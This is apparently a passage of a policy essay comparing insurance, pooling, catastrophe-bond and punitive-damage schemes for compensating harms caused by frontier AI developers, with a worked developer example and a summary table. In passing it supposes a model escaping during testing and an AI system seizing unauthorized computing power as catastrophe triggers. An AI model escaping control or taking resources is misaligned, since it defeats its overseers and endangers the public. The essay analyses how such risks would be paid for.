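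The obvious objection is moral hazard, since D would know that others will pay part of the bill. Friedman mainly answers that rivals would pay only after D had run out of money. D would therefore be as careful as it is today, but no more so. Friedman adds that victims already bear the cost of D's carelessness. Moving that cost to rivals would place it on companies that can recognize reckless behavior and press D to stop.

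Friedman concedes that waiting for bankruptcy could be a mistake if the developer were close to a major safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. Rivals could instead start paying once damages exceed a fixed amount, and treat the money as a loan.

The scheme becomes harder to defend when developers differ greatly in size. If a startup with $1 billion caused $20 billion of damage, a formula based on computing power and revenue would charge most of the remaining $19 billion to the largest companies. A company like Alphabet would then have a strong reason to watch startups closely, but also a reason to want fewer of them.

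### Pools that start with smaller losses

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb losses that recur but are not catastrophic, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses.

Shipowners and reactor owners do nearly the reverse, pricing smaller losses individually and sharing the large ones. This approach has an advantage, because a developer's record is most informative about its risk when losses are frequent. If every developer paid the same into Stetler's pool, the insurance system would not use its best evidence about which developers are careless. The pool could avoid this by basing contributions on each member's record.

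Stetler argues that the tiers would align developers' incentives with other people's and turn safety practices into standards that insurers can use. Eligibility rules, which officials could update as the technology changes, would produce part of this effect. If federal reinsurance required D's monitoring, D might adopt it even if its premium stayed the same.

Afroze proposes mutual pools for AI agents in finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that build or use the agents would have to join once they passed a certain size. This would include an employer that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, or a software company whose systems processed more than 100,000 credit applications.

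Contributions would rise with the number of people affected and fall for members with good safety practices, such as regular bias audits and human oversight. Afroze would publish the formula so that members could see how much each improvement would save them. Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim itself and share the cost between $50 million and $500 million with the other pools. Reinsurers would cover anything above $500 million.

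The pool would pay victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault, then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence had caused the harm. This would restore much of the incentive to prevent harm that members lose when they share losses, provided the negligent member could pay.

These pools fit routine harms better than the catastrophes that frontier developers might cause. A model that escaped during testing would have made no hiring or credit decisions, so its developer might not belong to any pool. A $2 billion claim would also require $1.5 billion of reinsurance, which reinsurers may not want to sell. Afroze suggests that the pools could eventually use their reserves to build their own reinsurer, as the shipping clubs did.

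Afroze wants membership to be compulsory to prevent adverse selection, but also suggests that the pools might begin as voluntary. The safest companies would then have the most reason to wait, although a discount for joining early might attract some of them.

### A federal backstop that comes last

Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a government backstop but put it into effect in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, because a backstop without loss data would be a commitment "in the dark". Private insurance would pay for losses first, then the industry through retrospective assessments, and then the government.

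CSIS suggests private cover of about $500 million and an industry layer in the low tens of billions, and attributes these figures to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But in that paper's discussion of catastrophes, Trout and colleagues give $500 million and $13 billion as the layers of the American nuclear system, and their diagram for AI shows only illustrative proportions. The CSIS figures therefore rest on a nuclear precedent, not on an estimate of what AI developers need or can afford. An industry layer of $20 billion, split equally among five developers, would require $4 billion from each.

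Suppose each developer pays an individual price for the first $500 million of coverage, and the five developers split the cost of everything above it equally. For a $2 billion loss, monitoring would save D $3.75 million on the first layer and $2.25 million on the rest. That $6 million total is too little to persuade D to monitor. To persuade it, the individually priced layer would have to reach about $833 million, or the industry layer would also have to charge riskier developers more.

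CSIS says that if AI turns out to be insurable, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But an unused guarantee can still be a subsidy, like the nuclear liability cap. Trout and colleagues propose that the government ask for something in return for the guarantee, such as security requirements or premiums. They note that the nuclear program has earned the government a modest net income.

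*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) also argues that the state should be the insurer of last resort. To charge each developer for its own risk, the state would need to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened. Trout has since suggested doing this with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, but thinks they need considerable work before a government could use them.

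Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's claim of about $1.4 billion, and they didn't settle until January 2024. To avoid a similar dispute, CSIS wants the law to name the kinds of model failure it covers, the size of loss that triggers payment, and the official who decides.

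### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how a catastrophe bond, in which investors take the place of an insurer, would work for AI. A developer sets up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and pays the investors a yearly return called a coupon. If a specified kind of disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes toward the damage. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims don't depend on rival developers' ability to pay.

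Each developer's coupon would consist of a base rate and a surcharge tied to its score on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", so safer developers would pay less. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safety practices, much as agencies rate borrowers' credit.

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money each year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want four to six times that amount on top, making the coupon 10 to 14 percent. The insurers Trout asked quoted 6 to 10 percent of the limit, so bonds would not obviously be cheaper.

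Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could raise $350 million to $500 million in total, or $70 million to $100 million each if they issued separate bonds. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but this depends on new laws and greater investor confidence.

The high coupon makes safety more valuable to D. If D's bond held $100 million, and investors charged six times the expected loss both before and after D adopted its monitoring, the monitoring would cut D's coupon from $9 million to $4.5 million a year. If D owned $1 billion, it would also save $7.5 million on its own losses, and the total saving of $12 million would be enough to persuade it to adopt the monitoring.

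But D would lose everything it owned in a $2 billion accident with or without the bond, so it would have no financial reason to issue one. A government would probably have to make the bonds compulsory, and AI Frontiers suggests making them a condition of a developer's license.

The bond's contract must also define a disaster. Basing payment on the damages a court awards is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of a certain amount of computing power, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm. A contract could also pay out when industry-wide losses passed a set level, but D's own safety would then have less effect on whether its bond paid. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

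Investors also have reason to be cautious, because an AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall at the same time as the bond lost its value, whereas hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. Investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but the cost would presumably raise the coupon.

Trout and colleagues doubt that catastrophe bonds can replace insurers' work. Somebody still has to assess each developer, and investors know far less about AI than the developers do. These bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought them at plausible prices, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But it might just mean that investors couldn't judge the danger.

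### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also wants compulsory insurance, with individual premiums based on each developer's models, tests and uses. D would save up to $15 million by adopting its monitoring. For losses too large for an insurer, Weil considers shared residual liability and a public backstop. But some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, or might stop the courts from functioning.

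Weil's answer is to charge developers for such disasters before they happen. When a developer's practices nearly cause a catastrophe, a court would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm actually done. The court would set them high enough to make the developer pay for the risk it had taken. In simplified form,

punitive damages = (yearly chance of the catastrophe × harm nobody could pay for) ÷ yearly chance of a near miss.

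Suppose D has $2 billion in insurance, $1 billion of its own, and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. The other $47 billion would go unpaid, which is an expected $47 million a year. If D has a 5 percent chance each year of a near miss, the damages for each near miss should be $47 million divided by 0.05, or $940 million.

These damages could lead D to adopt a safeguard it would otherwise reject. In the earlier example, an $8 million safeguard that halved the chance of this disaster would save D only about $1.5 million a year. If the safeguard also halved the chance of a near miss, D would save another $23.5 million in expected punitive damages and would adopt it.

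The method works only if near misses are fairly common. If D had only a 1 percent chance of one each year, the damages would have to be $4.7 billion, far more than D could pay. The court would also have to estimate the chance and cost of something that didn't happen. If its estimate of the chance were ten times too high, the damages would be too.

Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree about punitive damages. Limiting or banning them would make liability easier to insure, because insurers could better predict what they might owe. Weil would expand them because compensation alone can never cover the largest risks.

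Punitive damages could also discourage developers from reporting near misses, since a developer might owe $940 million for one. CSIS wants an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year in return for confidentiality and some protection from punishment. Combining such a system with punitive damages would require some compromise, such as lower damages for developers that report promptly.

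### The case for regulating directly

The government could instead require safeguards or forbid dangerous systems without involving insurers. The argument for direct regulation is strongest for losses far above any policy limit, which insurers have little reason to prevent. A regulator can impose these rules however large the potential loss.

Direct rules also don't depend on the courts holding developers responsible. Insurance gives a developer little reason to be careful if victims can't prove who harmed them. Trout acknowledges that insurance works poorly for harms that are spread thinly over many people or have no clear cause.

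Insurers are also less accountable to the public. CSIS notes that they are unelected and don't have to weigh public interests beyond their own losses. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price a developer's safety well, which is another reason not to rely on them.

The main reply is that regulators lack the same information that insurers do. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, and Trout argues that an agency would struggle to judge these systems for the same reasons an insurer would. Rules can also go out of date quickly. In Friedman's example, a rule requiring audits only for models above a certain number of parameters would fail if smaller models became equally dangerous.

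This reply is more convincing against detailed technical rules than against simple ones. A regulator doesn't need to know the exact chance of an accident to require that a developer be able to shut down its agents quickly.

Some critics fear that insurance would make governments complacent and keep them from building their own expertise. Trout agrees that the worry is reasonable but argues that private and public rules can support each other. For instance, insurers promoted airbags privately, then pressed the American government to require them. An insurer's safety conditions could similarly become law after a trial period, but only if the government had enough expertise to tell which ones had worked.

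Without regulation, insurance is least useful when its price ignores risk altogether. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict rules.

### What lawmakers and developers support

In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. Each would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

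The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to the schemes above because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. If D owned only $1 billion, liability alone would not persuade it to adopt its monitoring, but an insurance requirement like Trout's or Weil's could. The draft would also control developers directly by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow.

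Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder. As introduced in July, it would have required the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, and Weil argued then that a single amendment could link these audits to compulsory insurance. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

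Several state bills would reduce developers' liability instead of insuring it. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would presume that companies with certified AI systems are not liable for the harms their certificate covers. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the certifier. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would also have shielded certified developers. Connecticut's pilot program, due to start in July 2027, will let companies use a certificate as evidence in court but will not give them full protection.

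A liability shield can weaken the incentives that individual premiums create. Suppose certification halved the damages D could expect to pay. Monitoring would then cut D's premium by $7.5 million instead of $15 million, so D would adopt it only if the certifier required it.

CSIS defends certification on the grounds that the state would license the certifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio plans forbid certifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model of certification, funded the CSIS paper.

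The leading developers have shown more interest in common standards than in sharing losses. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on FINRA. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act. A standards body could require D's monitoring but would not compensate the people D harmed.

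On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These steps may lower the risk of a disaster, but they don't change who would pay for the damage.

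Developers' contracts already limit what they owe their customers. CSIS cites OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability at 12 months of the customer's fees. A customer that paid $1 million a year could recover at most $1 million under the contract, even if a faulty agent cost it $50 million. Such a cap generally doesn't bind people outside the contract whom the agent harms, the group most of these schemes aim to protect.

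### Which parts are priced individually, and which are shared?

The last column shows how much D's $8 million monitoring saves it each year. The figures for shared residual liability and catastrophe bonds assume that D owns $1 billion.

| Scheme | Who takes part | Individually priced | Shared | What D saves a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate, through a mutual or a joint underwriting association | A few frontier developers, by law | The premium, if the insurer bases it on risk | Losses up to about $2 billion | $3 million with equal shares; $15 million with individual premiums |
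| Friedman's residual liability | All frontier developers, by law | Each developer's own losses, until its money runs out | The unpaid remainder, divided by a risk formula | $7.5 million if the formula measures size; $12.8 million if it measures true risk |
| Stetler's three tiers | Frontier developers, by law | Private insurance, if the insurer bases its price on risk | Recurring losses through a pool; extreme losses through federal reinsurance | Depends on the size and price of each tier |
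| Afroze's sector pools | Larger builders and users of AI agents in three sectors, eventually by law | Contributions, partly; money recovered from negligent members | Claims up to $50 million within a sector and up to $500 million across sectors | Nothing, unless D belongs to a pool |
| CSIS's staged backstop | Private insurers, the AI industry and the government | Roughly the first $500 million | An industry layer, then federal money | $6 million if the industry layer has equal shares |
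| Catastrophe bonds from AI Frontiers | Developers, by choice or by law | The coupon | Nothing among developers, if each issues its own bond | $12 million with a $100 million bond |
| Weil's compulsory insurance and punitive damages | Frontier developers, by law | The premium, and damages for near misses | Possibly the losses above what insurers can cover | Up to $15 million, plus any punitive damages avoided |
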